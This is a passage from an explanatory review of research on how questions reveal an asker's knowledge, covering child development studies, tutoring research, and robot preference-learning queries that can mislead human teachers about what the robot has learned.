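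Baratgin and colleagues therefore changed who asked. Of 62 three-year-olds, half heard the story from an adult and half from NAO, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall. A member of the team told the second group that NAO knew nothing and that they would be its teacher. The robot got the names of colours wrong and said it had heard a story it didn't understand. The right answer came from 8 of the 31 children (26%) with the adult and 18 of the 31 (58%) with the robot, so the odds of success were about four times as high with the robot. When children also had to say correctly where the chocolate really was, 19% succeeded with the adult and 45% with the robot.

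The robot itself may explain little of the result. Children in that group also had a different role, heard repeatedly that the asker was ignorant and practised correcting it. When a child answered correctly, the robot repeated the answer wrongly, and the researchers counted the answer only if the child corrected the robot. Baratgin and colleagues attribute the result largely to the child's role as teacher. They mention an unpublished study of a different reasoning task in which a puppet, or a man dressed as a robot, worked about as well. An adult who convincingly claimed not to understand the story might therefore work just as well.

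The difference between the groups suggests that children take the same words as a test from someone who seems to know the answer and as a request for help from someone who doesn't. The experiment doesn't show that all three-year-olds understand false beliefs. More than 40% still failed with the robot, and the 58% who gave the right answer about Maxi were not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing, although the extra step of correcting the robot makes lucky guesses less likely.

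### Other reasons for asking

People don't ask questions only to fill a gap in their knowledge, as exam questions show. A father who asks his small daughter "Where do the plates go?" is teaching her. A guest who says "The plates go in here, don't they?" is already fairly sure and is making a *confirmation check*. "Could you put the plates away?" is an *indirect request* phrased as a question about the hearer's ability, and the hearer can't tell from it whether the speaker knows where the plates go.

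Wording helps listeners recognize a confirmation check or a polite request, but teaching questions often use exactly the same words as sincere requests for information. Bascandziev, Shafto and Bonawitz (2025), in *Prosodic Cues Support Inferences About the Question's Pedagogical Intent*, tested whether people can tell these two apart from *prosody*, the rhythm, stress and melody of speech. They recorded eight speakers asking 100 questions, such as "How do dolphins sleep?", both as if to teach someone and as if to find out the answer. Each speaker asked every question in both ways as if to a child and again as if to an adult. The researchers then played the recordings without context to 128 listeners, who judged whether each question was meant to teach or to get information.

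The listeners were right 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With questions addressed to a child, they recognised 65% of the teaching questions but only 53% of the sincere ones, which was not reliably better than chance. People seem to expect adults to be teaching when they talk to children. Another 128 American listeners judged recordings in Macedonian, which probably few or none of them understood, and were right 66% of the time. Their higher score may be due to the different speakers rather than the language, but it shows that listeners can use the sound of a question without understanding the words.

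Bascandziev and colleagues also tested children, using some of the clearest English recordings. Each child heard two people ask the same question and had to say which one was teaching. Four-year-olds were right 49% of the time, five-year-olds 54%, six-year-olds 56% and adults 64%. Four-year-olds can apparently tell the two kinds of question apart when they know whether the asker has the answer, so they may be unable to judge from the voice whether the asker has it.

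These speakers knew they were supposed to sound different. To find out whether people do this spontaneously, the researchers recorded 35 parents playing two games with their children. In one, the parent learned some facts and quizzed the child on them before giving the answers. In the other, the child learned the facts and the parent asked to find out. Listeners classified 53% of the parents' questions correctly. When parents began with the game in which the child was the teacher, accuracy for their sincere questions fell to 47%, perhaps because parents tend to sound like teachers until they have had a turn at teaching.

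The differences in sound were still measurable. In Macedonian, teaching questions addressed to adults lasted 2.9 seconds on average, and sincere ones lasted 1.9. English questions that start with a word like "what" or "how" normally fall in pitch at the end, but the teaching questions tended to rise in the acted recordings that listeners had classified most accurately. A rise can also show that the asker knows part of the answer. Bascandziev and colleagues give an example from earlier research in which someone asks a coworker "What's her name?" about a new secretary, with rising pitch at the end. The coworker says "Gina", and the asker replies that this can't be right because the name starts with an S.

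Prosody is a weak guide outside the laboratory. Listeners got 53% of natural questions right, when chance was 50%. In ordinary conversation, people can also use what they know about the speaker and the situation, and that knowledge probably matters more than prosody.

### A second question as a hint

A question can change listeners' beliefs if they think the asker knows the answer. In *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow‐Up Questions*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2020) studied this with a guessing game. A child guesses which of two cups has a sticker inside, and the experimenter asks, "Is that your final guess?" In one version, the experimenter has looked in the cups and says so. In the other, she says she hasn't looked and doesn't know either.

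The researchers use Bayes' rule to explain why the first child has more reason to switch. If adults readily say when a child is right but are reluctant to say when a child is wrong, an adult who knows the answer and says neither "Yes" nor "No" is more likely to have heard a wrong answer than a right one. If the adult doesn't know the answer, the follow-up gives the child no information about the cups.

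Bonawitz and colleagues looked for this habit in recordings of mothers talking to children aged two to six. They could check the accuracy of 84 answers that received a follow-up. Mothers approved 92% of the 64 right answers and followed the other 8% with a neutral question. They corrected 65% of the 20 wrong answers and followed the other 35% with a neutral question. The sample is small, but it shows how strong the hint could be. A child guessing between two cups has an even chance of being wrong. If the experimenter behaved like these mothers, her neutral question would raise that chance to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.08), or about 0.81.

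Across four experiments with 224 children, most of them four or five years old, 62 of 112 (55%) switched their answer when the experimenter knew the correct one, and 31 of 112 (28%) did when she didn't. Repetition alone can't explain this difference, because both groups heard the same follow-up. In the fourth experiment, which had no practice rounds, children in both groups switched less often, but the difference remained (14 of 36 compared with 5 of 36). Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that without practice, a child may think the experimenter didn't hear the first answer.

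Teachers, lawyers and psychologists often repeat a question to find out how sure a child is. These results suggest that repeating the question can make the child less sure. If the child then changes the answer, an adult who meant the question neutrally may conclude that the first answer was a guess.

### How listeners recognise an indirect request

Trott and Bergen (2018), in *Individual Differences in Mentalizing Capacity Predict Indirect Request Comprehension*, examined a similar inference with remarks such as "It's cold in here", which may be a complaint or a request to turn on the heater. Forty-two adults read eight short stories in which they talked to another character. In one, the heater in a car is broken. The reader always knew about the problem, but the other character was present to learn of it in only half of the stories. Readers then chose the better paraphrase of that character's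 last remark.

Listeners chose the request 76% of the time when the speaker seemed unaware of the problem and 30% of the time when the speaker seemed aware of it. A second experiment with 78 people gave similar figures, 71% and 29%. Trott and Bergen also had these people read a short story by Ernest Hemingway and answer questions about the characters' thoughts and feelings. Differences in their scores helped explain how much the speaker's knowledge affected their interpretations.

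"It's cold in here" is a statement, but the same reasoning should apply to many questions. "Is the heater on?" is probably a request if the passenger thinks the heater works, and probably a joke if the passenger knows it doesn't. Deciding what kind of question someone has asked therefore depends partly on what the observer already thinks the person knows. An observer who starts with the wrong idea can interpret the question in a way that seems to confirm it. For example, someone who thinks a new colleague is an expert may hear a sincere question as a clever challenge and come away more impressed.

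### The listener's own knowledge gets in the way

Listeners often wrongly assume at first that the asker knows what they know, because people find it hard to set aside their own knowledge. In Trott and Bergen's first experiment, about a fifth of readers either ignored what the speaker knew or let it influence them in the wrong direction. All the readers knew that the heater was broken, and some may have interpreted the speaker's remark as if the speaker knew it too.

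Trott and Bergen review other evidence of this bias. Listeners following a speaker's instructions sometimes look at objects that they know the speaker can't see. People who know enough to recognise a sarcastic remark make more mistakes when they predict how someone without that information will take it. Time pressure makes it harder to adopt another person's point of view. One explanation, *egocentric anchoring and adjustment*, is that people first interpret a remark from their own perspective and then correct for the other person's, which takes time and effort. Other researchers have found that people take the speaker's perspective into account sooner when a task is more interactive, so the bias may be smaller in real conversation.

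The same bias might have contributed to the heuristic result in Aguirre and colleagues' study. The viewers had watched the hand move both objects, so they knew the second object was no longer where the actor had left it. That knowledge may have made the object seem an obvious thing for him to ask about. The experiment doesn't show how much of the result comes from this bias and how much from simple knowledge tracking.

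A teacher who knows a subject well could overestimate what a pupil knows when the pupil asks a question. If the answer seems obvious, the teacher may assume that the pupil knows it too and is only checking, or the teacher may see a deeper problem behind the question and assume that the pupil has seen it as well.

### What if the asker is a machine?

Apart from one remote-controlled robot, the askers in all these experiments were people, so what follows is inference.

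Observers who assume that a machine knows what it doesn't know will sometimes think it is asking about something it can't represent. Suppose the dish robot asks its owner to choose between two motions that differ in height and, by accident, in speed. The owner knows that nobody has taught the robot how fast to move, and so takes the question to be about speed. But the robot has no concept of speed, and treats the owner's choice as a preference about height. Aguirre and colleagues can reasonably call such mistakes mostly harmless among people, because John learns where his phone is and can say that he meant the laptop. But the robot learns something false about height, and neither it nor the owner notices. The owner could avoid this by finding out which preferences the robot can learn, but the question doesn't reveal them.

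Under the second assumption, people's responses should depend on how much they think the machine already knows. If they see it as ignorant, as the children saw NAO, they should treat its questions as sincere and try to help. If they think it has the answer, they may hear a neutral question as a hint that they are wrong. This could happen even with the dish robot. In the earlier example, the owner picks the wrong motion one time in ten, so a single answer leaves the robot 90% sure of the height, and it might sensibly show the same pair again to check. An owner who takes the repeated question as a polite correction will switch to the other motion. The two answers then cancel out, leaving the robot as unsure as it was before it asked.

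## How well do questions reveal what human learners know?

A tutor can use a student's questions to learn what the student knows only if the questions depend on that knowledge and the tutor interprets them correctly. Researchers have mostly tested these conditions separately, the first by comparing students' questions with their exam results and the second by comparing tutors' judgements with what students can do.

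*Inferring What the Student Knows in One-to-One Tutoring* (Person, Graesser and colleagues, 1994) tests whether students' questions reveal what they know. The researchers filmed all 27 undergraduates in a research methods course, so the sample included both strong and weak students. Each student had two sessions of about an hour, with different tutors, on topics students usually find hard, such as graphs, statistics and the design of experiments. The three tutors were psychology graduate students who knew the subject well but had little tutoring experience. Technical problems ruled out ten of the 54 recordings. In the remaining 44 sessions, students asked an average of 21 questions per session.

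### Sorting the questions

Person and colleagues counted requests such as "Tell me what a main effect is" as questions. Trained judges sorted each question by what it asked for and what had prompted it.

The questions fell into 18 content categories. Some questions need only a word or two in answer, such as "Is the answer five?", while others need several sentences, such as "What is the difference between a t-test and an F-test?" A *deep-reasoning question* is one whose answer has to trace a line of logic, a chain of causes, or someone's goals and plans. The six categories that qualify cover what caused something, what would follow from it, someone's purpose, how to do something, what makes an action possible, and why an expected event didn't happen. For example, "Why isn't there an interaction?" is a deep-reasoning question, but "How many degrees of freedom are on this variable?" isn't.

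Only 22% of the students' questions were deep in this sense, and more than half of those were about how to do something, which a student can ask without understanding much. Graesser and Person (1994), in *Question Asking During Tutoring*, analysed the same sessions along with 22 sessions in which seventh graders got help with algebra. These children were struggling with algebra, yet 39% of their questions were deep, mainly because 29% of their questions were about how to do something. So a large share of deep questions doesn't by itself indicate a strong student, and an observer would have to compare students working on similar tasks.

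The judges also looked at what had prompted each question. A *knowledge-deficit question* comes from a gap or contradiction the student has noticed. For example, when a tutor asked whether there was a main effect for gender, one student replied, "What is a main effect?" A *common-ground question* checks that two people share the same understanding, as in "Intersecting lines means there's an interaction, right?" Students asked a few other questions to get the tutor to do something or to steer the conversation.

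Person and colleagues give shares of 0.33 for knowledge-deficit questions and 0.89 for common-ground questions, which total more than 1 even though each question could have only one cause in this analysis. Graesser and Person give 0.60 for common-ground questions in the same sessions, which brings the total for all four causes to 1. They also report that 89% of students' common-ground questions sought confirmation of something the student already believed, which is probably where the 0.89 came from.

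By the corrected figure, about half of the students' questions were confirmation checks. A tutor who took every question as a sign of ignorance would often be wrong, because students making these checks already had an answer in mind, and it was frequently right.

### Which students asked what

The researchers compared the students' behaviour with their scores on 150 multiple-choice exam questions. A negative correlation means students who showed more of a behaviour tended to score lower.

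| What the researchers measured | Correlation with exam score | Statistically significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions the student asked | −0.22 | No |
| Share of questions that were knowledge-deficit questions | 0.15 | No |
| Share of questions that were deep-reasoning questions | 0.44 | Yes |
| Share of the student's answers that were complete | 0.32 | No |
| Share of answers that were wrong, vague or missing | −0.52 | Yes |
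| Share of "yes" replies to "Do you understand?" | 0.07 | No |
| Share of "no" replies to "Do you understand?" | 0.42 | Yes |

Students who asked more questions tended to get lower final grades, which included laboratory reports and homework, but the correlation (−0.34) was significant only at the 10% level. Grades had a correlation of 0.43 with complete answers and −0.49 with wrong, vague or missing ones.

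Person and colleagues conclude that answers are the most reliable guide to a student's understanding and question quality only a marginal one. The correlations alone don't establish this. With 27 students, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.07 to 0.70 for deep questions and, ignoring the minus sign, from about 0.17 to 0.75 for poor answers. These ranges overlap so much that either measure could be the better guide.

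Their argument is stronger if we consider how often a tutor gets each kind of evidence. A student who asks 21 questions an hour, 22% of them deep, gives the tutor fewer than five deep questions. Tutors asked about 95 questions an hour, and around 40% tested the student's knowledge, so a tutor hears nearly 40 answers to such questions in the same time. Each answer is also rather like a response to a small exam item, so it's unsurprising that answers predict exam scores.

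Graesser and Person found that the relation between students' questions and their exam scores changed during the course. The number of questions a student asked had a correlation with exam scores of −0.56 in the first half and −0.12 in the second. The share of knowledge-deficit questions had no relation to scores at first (−0.01) but a positive one later (0.35). Good students may have learned to use the tutor to fill gaps in their knowledge. But the topics changed halfway through, so the difference could equally come from the subject matter.

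### What these correlations leave out

Exam scores measure a student's general competence in the subject. Only a tenth of the exam items concerned information covered in the tutoring sessions, and by the time of the exam the tutor had presumably filled some of the gaps that prompted the questions. Person and colleagues say that knowledge-deficit questions are a poor source for judging understanding, but they have shown this only for general competence. A tutor can still learn what to explain next from a question like "What is a main effect?"

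The analysis also used only the type and number of questions, not their content. One student was looking at a graph of a significant interaction, which means that the effect of one variable depended on another. The graph's lines didn't cross, and she asked, "But I thought the lines had to intersect for the interaction to be significant?" The lines only have to depart from parallel. From her question, a tutor can tell which false rule she has been using and that she has just noticed a problem with it. In the correlations, it counts the same as a knowledge-deficit question from someone who has forgotten a word. So the study probably underestimates how much information questions carry.

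### "Do you understand?"

More than a third of the tutors' questions were like "Do you understand?" or "Okay?" Students said yes to 57% of these, said no to 7%, and didn't answer the rest. The tutors asked 95 questions an hour, so they got about 19 "yes" replies and two "no" replies an hour to questions of this kind.

When tutors asked students whether they understood, "yes" replies had almost no relation to exam scores. Students may have believed they understood or said so to be polite. Tutors often accept the reply and move on to the next topic.

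The "no" replies were more common among students with higher scores. Similarly, an earlier study of physics students found that the better ones were more likely to say they hadn't understood. A student needs some grasp of an explanation to notice which part doesn't make sense. The tutor should therefore believe a student who says no and explain the point again, but shouldn't conclude that the student is one of the weaker ones.

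Person and colleagues also saw signs of a curved relationship between exam grades and "yes" replies. Students with B and C grades said yes just over 60% of the time, compared with 46% for A students and 52% for the weakest group. The researchers call this result marginal and say it needs confirmation.

### Gaps that students don't ask about

Person and colleagues found no good evidence that weak or strong students ask more knowledge-deficit questions, or that average students ask the most or the fewest. Weak students could ask more because they have more gaps in their knowledge, while strong students could ask more because they keep closer track of what they don't know.

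Perhaps the opposing tendencies cancel out. A student asks about a gap only if they have it, notice it and are willing to mention it. Suppose, for illustration, that a weak student has gaps in 60% of the points in a lesson, notices a third of them and mentions half of those. This student will ask about 10% of the points. A strong student who has gaps in only 20% of the points, notices three quarters of them and mentions two thirds of those will also ask about 10%. A tutor would hear equally many questions from both students, although the weak student has three times as many gaps. The tutor would also learn of half of the strong student's gaps but only a sixth of the weak student's.

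There is good evidence that students miss gaps in their own knowledge. Person and colleagues cite studies in which readers overlooked contradictions in scientific texts and mathematical problems. Some readers may explain a contradiction away instead of asking about it. Students who don't notice a gap lack Socratic ignorance, the awareness that they don't know something, so they can't ask about it even if the tutor is friendly and has plenty of time.

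Even when students notice a gap in their knowledge, they may avoid asking about it for social reasons. Earlier research in classrooms found that pupils may fear looking ignorant, seeming unable to work independently or interrupting a teacher who doesn't want to stop. Stereotypes may also make girls more reluctant than boys to seek help with mathematics. Students may keep quiet even with a private tutor, when no classmates are listening, because saying "I don't understand" after an explanation can sound like a criticism of the tutor.

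How often students ask questions depends heavily on the setting. Graesser and Person estimate that a student asks 0.11 questions an hour in a classroom and 26.5 with a tutor, about 240 times as many. In another study, students asked about 135 questions an hour when they used a program in which they pointed to part of a picture or text and chose a question from a menu. The higher rate with a tutor doesn't mean that students know less there. Embarrassment can't explain all of the differences either, because students in a classroom have to share the teacher's time, and students using the program could learn from it only by asking questions. But a teacher who takes silence in a classroom as understanding will miss most of the questions students would ask elsewhere.

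### Knowing enough to ask

At a computing seminar intended for beginners, the beginners asked few questions, while more experienced programmers asked many and dominated the discussion. This led Miyake and Norman (1978), in *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough*, to propose that people ask the most questions when material is slightly beyond what they know. Experts have nothing to ask about an easy introduction, and beginners don't understand advanced material well enough to think of questions about it.

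They tested this on 60 undergraduates who knew nothing about computers or text editors. Half of them first practised three commands in a simple editor for 25 to 50 minutes. Everyone then studied one of two manuals for a different editor called NED, and said their thoughts and questions aloud. The easy manual used ordinary language and began with examples, while the hard one was more technical and began with abstract explanations. The experimenter answered no questions, so that everyone had the same information.

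| Average number of questions | Easy manual | Hard manual |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 20.9 | 16.2 |
| Students with some training | 6.5 | 19.1 |

Trained students asked far fewer questions than novices about the easy manual and slightly more about the hard one. This supports the prediction, but the evidence is much stronger for the easy manual. Novices with the hard manual asked 16 questions on average, only three fewer than trained students, and individual counts varied by about 10 in either direction. This difference became statistically significant only after Miyake and Norman adjusted for how many questions each person had asked while learning an unfamiliar board game. The two manuals also presented ideas in a different order, so difficulty may not fully explain the results.

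Even so, the experiment shows why the number of questions is a poor guide to knowledge. An observer who doesn't know how hard the material is can't tell whether someone who asks few questions has mastered it or is lost. Social pressure not to ask is unlikely to explain the pattern, since the experimenter had asked everyone to voice their questions.

What people ask can be more revealing. One learner in the transcripts asked "Is NED a person?", and that question alone shows that the learner hadn't yet worked out what the manual was about. But questions can also be too vague to show where the problem lies. In *Question asking*, Van der Meij asked fifth graders to indicate the meanings of a set of words and let them ask for help. When they had to produce their own questions, children with little prior knowledge asked fewer specific questions and more global ones. So a vague question may still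 be a sign that the asker knows little, even if it doesn't help a teacher as much in finding out what is missing.

### Do tutors judge their students correctly?

Person and colleagues suggest that tutors judge what students understand mainly from their answers. Their study can't show this, because the researchers did the coding and never asked the tutors what they had concluded.

In *Can Tutors Diagnose Students' Understanding?* (Jeong, Siler and Chi, 1997), undergraduates studying biology or nursing taught eighth graders about blood circulation. Twice in each session, the student drew and explained the path of the blood, while the tutor separately drew and explained what they thought the student believed. Complete recordings were available for 15 pairs.

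When a student lacked one of the 38 pieces of correct knowledge the researchers checked for, the tutor realised this 63% of the time. But tutors detected only 7% of the incorrect ideas that students expressed in their drawings and explanations. They identified the student's overall picture of the circulation 82% of the time when it was the most accurate one, but only 15% of the time when it was any other. The 82% is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because tutors credited students with the most accurate picture in 77% of cases, and always doing so would have scored 100% on this measure.

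*Do Tutors' Content Knowledge and Beliefs About Learning Influence Their Assessment* (Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues, 2010) later found a similar bias in 22 pairs, each a university student tutoring a German seventh grader. It used methods from a fuller 2004 study by Chi, Siler and Jeong. After the lesson, the children took a multiple-choice test in which each wrong option represented a particular misconception, and the tutors predicted their answers. The children chose a misconception on 43% of the questions, but the tutors expected them to do so on only 26%. Only 36% of the children drew a correct picture of the circulation, while the tutors credited 82% with one.

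Tutors who knew more about the subject were more accurate, with correlations of nearly 0.5. This is somewhat reassuring, since experts might find it harder to imagine not knowing something. More accurate tutors also had students who understood the circulation better at the end (a correlation of 0.59). Herppich and colleagues see this as a sign that accurate judgement helps students learn. However, good learning might instead produce the accuracy, because tutors who assume that their students have understood will automatically be more accurate about students who have.

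Teaching experience doesn't seem to make tutors better at judging what a learner believes. *Does Teaching Experience Help?* (Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues, 2011) compared 21 biology teachers, who had taught for 13 years on average, with 25 university students. On a scale from 0 to 11, the children's drawings scored 7.9 at the end of the lesson, while the tutors' drawings of what they thought the children believed scored 10.1. The teachers were no more accurate than the university students on this measure. Both groups were more confident in their judgements at the end than halfway through, although they had not become more accurate overall. Teachers who rated their judgements as more accurate tended to be right, but there was no such relationship among the university students.

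These tutors could use everything in the lesson, including answers, explanations and facial expressions, so their errors don't show how well tutors interpret questions in particular. A useful experiment would give tutors only a student's questions and ask them to predict the student's answers on a test. If they predicted badly from questions that clearly pointed to a misconception, the tutors would be misinterpreting the questions. If even experts who had studied many such questions predicted badly, the questions themselves would probably contain too little information.

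The study by Jeong and colleagues suggests that tutors can better judge what students know by only prompting them to explain. Each tutor taught one student freely, then worked with another using only general prompts to explain more, without giving any information about the subject. With only prompts, tutors noticed 70% of the missing knowledge, compared with 54% in ordinary tutoring, and 13% of the incorrect ideas, compared with none. The comparison is rough, because it includes only five ordinary sessions and the prompting always came second. But the result fits Jeong and colleagues' view that tutors tend to assume students know whatever they have been told, since tutors who only prompt haven't told students anything.

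## Why can a robot's most informative questions mislead its teacher?

People who teach a robot can go on believing that it is confused about something it learned several questions ago. In 2021, Habibian and colleagues traced this mistake to the way robots choose their questions. A robot that always asks the question that will teach it most may show its teacher motions that make it look as if it has learned very little.

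### How a robot learns from comparisons

The dish robot learns from its owner's choices between pairs of motions, a method called *preference learning*. Comparisons are useful because many people can't easily demonstrate what they want. Guiding a robot's arm by hand, for example, means coordinating several joints at once.

The robot describes each motion by a few *features*, such as how far the plates end up from the stack and how high the arm carries them. It assumes that the owner gives each feature a weight:

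score(motion) = θ₁ × stacking distance + θ₂ × height.

The robot is trying to learn these weights, which make up the owner's preferences θ. A negative weight on height means that the owner likes the plates carried low. Since people don't always pick the motion that suits them better, especially when there is little between the two, robots usually treat the choice as partly random:

P(owner picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(score(B) − score(A))).

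The owner picks A 73% of the time if A scores 1 point more than B, and 95% of the time if A scores 3 points more. After each choice, the robot uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the weights.

In *volume removal*, an older method of choosing questions, the robot asks the question that will rule out as much of its belief as possible, whichever answer the owner gives. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) found that this method sometimes produced pairs of motions that users couldn't tell apart. When the robot chose questions by information gain instead, users found them easier to answer and preferred what the robot learned. So informative questions were originally an improvement for the people answering them, and Habibian and colleagues were criticising the best method available.

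### Why features the robot knows still vary

Information gain depends only on how much the owner's answer would narrow the robot's belief about the weights, so it doesn't matter whether the motions show what the robot has already learned. If both motions scatter the plates equally badly, the penalties cancel, and the robot learns as much about height from the owner's choice as it would if both motions had stacked them.

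When only one motion stacks the plates, that difference affects the owner's choice, but the question can still be the best one available. Suppose the robot knows that a motion loses 1 point if it scatters the plates. To an owner who cares about height, a moderate difference in height is worth 3 points and a wide one 4. But a wide difference requires the arm to stay high throughout one of the motions, so it never comes down to the stack.

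| What the robot thinks the owner wants (each equally likely) | Motions it could show | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A low carry or a high carry | Moderate height difference, both stack | 0.72 |
| A low carry or a high carry | Wide height difference, only the low motion stacks | 0.83 |
| A low carry, or doesn't mind | Moderate height difference, both stack | 0.21 |
| A low carry, or doesn't mind | Moderate height difference, only the high motion stacks | 0.30 |

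A robot with no idea which height the owner prefers learns more by comparing motions at very different heights, even if one of them scatters the plates. Habibian and colleagues describe essentially this case. A robot that already suspects the owner prefers a low carry has a reason to make the low motion scatter the plates. If both motions stacked them, the robot could largely predict that the owner would pick the low one. Giving the low motion a fault makes the choice harder to predict, so the answer shows how much the owner cares about height.

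Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain the same tendency geometrically in *Improving through Interaction*. Information gain is highest for motions that tie on the robot's current estimate of the owner's preferences but otherwise differ as much as possible. If all possible motions are points on a globe, with the robot's current idea of the best one at the north pole, then points on the same line of latitude tie. The tied points that are farthest apart lie on the equator, a long way from the pole. So even as the robot's estimate improves, its questions keep showing mediocre motions, and the owner sees no progress.

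Dennler and colleagues tested this on simulated users who ranked four motions at a time. With four features to learn, the robot that used information gain estimated users' preferences more accurately than the one that used the researchers' own method, with an average alignment with the true preferences of 0.93 compared with 0.88 (1 is perfect). But the motions it showed were significantly worse by the users' own standards. A user who judged the robots by these motions would have thought the more accurate robot had learned less.

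### What the owner expects to see

To predict what an owner will conclude, Habibian and colleagues need a model of the observer. They start with z, the summary of what the robot has learned, which gives a mean and a spread for each feature. They then summarise each question in the same way, using the features of the motions it shows. The observer expects the two summaries to match:

P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²).

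Here μ_Q and σ_Q are the means and spreads of the features in question Q. The double bars stand for the distance between the two lists of numbers, so the expression inside the brackets is minus the sum of the squared differences. The closer a question is to what the robot has learned, the likelier the observer thinks the robot is to ask it. The observer then applies Bayes' rule to the last k questions:

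P(z | last k questions) ∝ P(z) × P(Q₁ | z) × … × P(Q_k | z).

This observer is much simpler than the ideal observer, who considers what the robot would gain from each question. The simpler observer treats a question as a sample of how the robot would behave if the owner put it to work now.

Suppose the robot is sure of stacking and unsure of height. It shows one motion with a stacking distance of 0 and a height of 0.2, and another with a stacking distance of 1 and a height of 0.8. With two motions, each feature's mean is halfway between its two values and its spread is half the gap. The owner considers two hypotheses, that the robot is unsure only of height and that it is unsure of both features.

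| | Stacking mean | Stacking spread | Height mean | Height spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Robot unsure only of height (true) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Robot unsure of both (false) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The question matches the false hypothesis exactly, so its relative likelihood is exp(0) = 1. It differs from the true one by 0.5 in each stacking figure, so the squared differences add up to 0.5 and the relative likelihood is exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. An owner who initially considered the two hypotheses equally likely would give the false one a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.61), or about 62%, after this question and about 82% after three such questions. If both motions had stacked the plates and only their heights had differed, the owner would have given the true hypothesis a probability of about 62% after one question and 82% after three.

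The formula gives only relative likelihoods. To get probabilities, the owner would have to divide by a total over every question the robot could ask, and these figures assume that this total is the same for both hypotheses. If each motion could either stack the plates or miss by 1, whatever its height, the totals would differ and the owner would reach 57% and 70% instead, which would still be misleading, but less so.

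The model also leaves out the owner's answers, because it assumes the robot's learning stays constant over the last few questions. Real owners remember some of what they have taught. An owner who is already 90% sure the robot can stack would still be 67% sure after three misleading questions. An owner who has paid attention may therefore be puzzled by the questions rather than wrong about what the robot knows.

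### What people concluded

Habibian and colleagues first tested the model in their online study of 50 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The robot arm was learning how high to move, how far to stay from a ball and whether to finish above a bowl. People rated its learning after each of six sets of three questions. In half of the sets the robot was unsure only of the height, and in the other half it was also unsure how far to stay from the ball.

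On average, people rated the preferences that the robot was unsure of as significantly less well learned than the others, based on its questions alone. These averages don't show how many individuals correctly judged how well the robot had learned all three preferences.

However, the robot in this study asked only *revealing questions*, which it chose with the observer model to show what it had learned as clearly as possible. The result shows that people can interpret such questions, but not that informative questions mislead them. It also isn't strong evidence for the exact formula, because a person who assumed that the robot was unsure of whatever differed between the motions would probably have given similar ratings.

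A follow-up with another 50 people tested whether questions are easier to interpret when each deals with only one preference. The robot was again unsure of the height and the ball. In one condition, each question showed what the robot had learned about every preference, and in the other, each question dealt with a single preference. The ratings didn't differ significantly (p = 0.66). That doesn't prove that the two kinds of question work equally well, and Habibian and colleagues expect questions about all the preferences at once to become harder to interpret as the number of preferences grows.

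The *Sort* task is the more direct test of whether informative questions mislead people. Ten people each taught a real robot arm which cup to pick up, which shelf to put it on and whether to place it at the front or back. The researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. Each person taught two versions of the robot, one that chose its questions only for information gain and one that also chose them to show what it had learned. After twelve questions, they rated on a seven-point scale how well the robot had learned each preference.

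With the purely informative robot, people's ratings were near the middle of the scale for all three preferences, including the two it had learned. With the other robot, they correctly recognised that it had learned the shelf and the position but not the cup. Ratings for the two robots differed statistically significantly on all three preferences.

Habibian and colleagues say the informative questions misled people, but a rating in the middle doesn't show that people were confidently wrong. The participants may have had no idea what the robot knew, thought it had half learned each preference, or disagreed with one another. With ten people, it is hard to tell which.

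In the same paper's simulations, observers could tell no more about the robot's learning from informative questions than from random ones. But these simulated observers followed the researchers' own model, so the result shows what the model implies and is not further evidence about people.

### When the owner assumes the wrong rule

The questions mislead the teacher because the robot picks those whose answers will teach it most, while the teacher expects them to resemble what the robot has learned. A teacher who knew how the robot picks its questions could learn a good deal about what it knows from the same questions.

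Suppose each question a robot asks shows its owner two motions with plates. If the robot has learned to stack, then in half of its questions one motion stacks the plates and the other scatters them, and in the other half both motions stack them. If it is unsure about stacking, the motions differ in this way in 90% of its questions, because it is trying to learn whether stacking matters. The owner sees four questions, two with this difference and two without, and starts with no view on whether the robot has learned to stack.

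For an owner who expects the questions to resemble what the robot has learned, the two questions where only one motion stacks the plates count against the robot as much as the two where both do count in its favour. The probability that it has learned to stack therefore stays at 50%, much like the ratings in the Sort task. An owner who knows the real rule compares the probability of these four questions if the robot has learned to stack (0.5⁴, or 0.0625) with their probability if it is unsure (0.9² × 0.1², or 0.0081), and becomes 89% sure that it has learned. The two questions where both motions stack the plates are strong evidence because a robot that was unsure of stacking would rarely ask them.

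An owner who knows the rule can still be misled by a single question. After one question with a difference, this owner would be 64% sure that the robot hadn't learned to stack. Knowing the rule helps only over several questions, and only if the owner has the detailed knowledge of the robot that an ideal observer needs.

The owner's mistake can also affect what the robot learns. Suppose the robot thinks the owner either wants a low carry or doesn't mind about height, and asks them to choose between a low motion that scatters the plates and a high one that stacks them. The owner wants a low carry but thinks the question is about stacking, so they pick the high motion. With the scores used earlier, the robot becomes 86% sure that the owner doesn't mind about height. It accounts for the owner caring about stacking, but wrongly assumes they also considered height.

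Some people who taught the robot in person said they didn't know which part of a question to focus on. One motion might get the height right but the stacking wrong, while the other did the reverse. Habibian and colleagues had expected teachers to choose based on the feature that mattered more to them. The researchers now suspect that a robot can vary several features at once when showing what it has learned, but should vary only one when it needs an answer.

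### Tests since 2021

Researchers long designed robots' questions without considering what the owner would infer from them. In *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023) describe what the owner learns this way as a side effect of methods that mostly aim at efficient learning. Several groups have since tested ways to correct the owner's beliefs about the robot.

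Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, had the robot say which feature it was unsure of before it asked. Twelve people taught a simulated arm to carry a mug of coffee, with and without these explanations. With them, the robot learned people's preferences better, and people found its questions easier to answer and their purpose easier to understand. The researchers didn't ask what people thought the robot already knew, but the results suggest that the motions alone hadn't made the purpose of the questions as clear as it could be.

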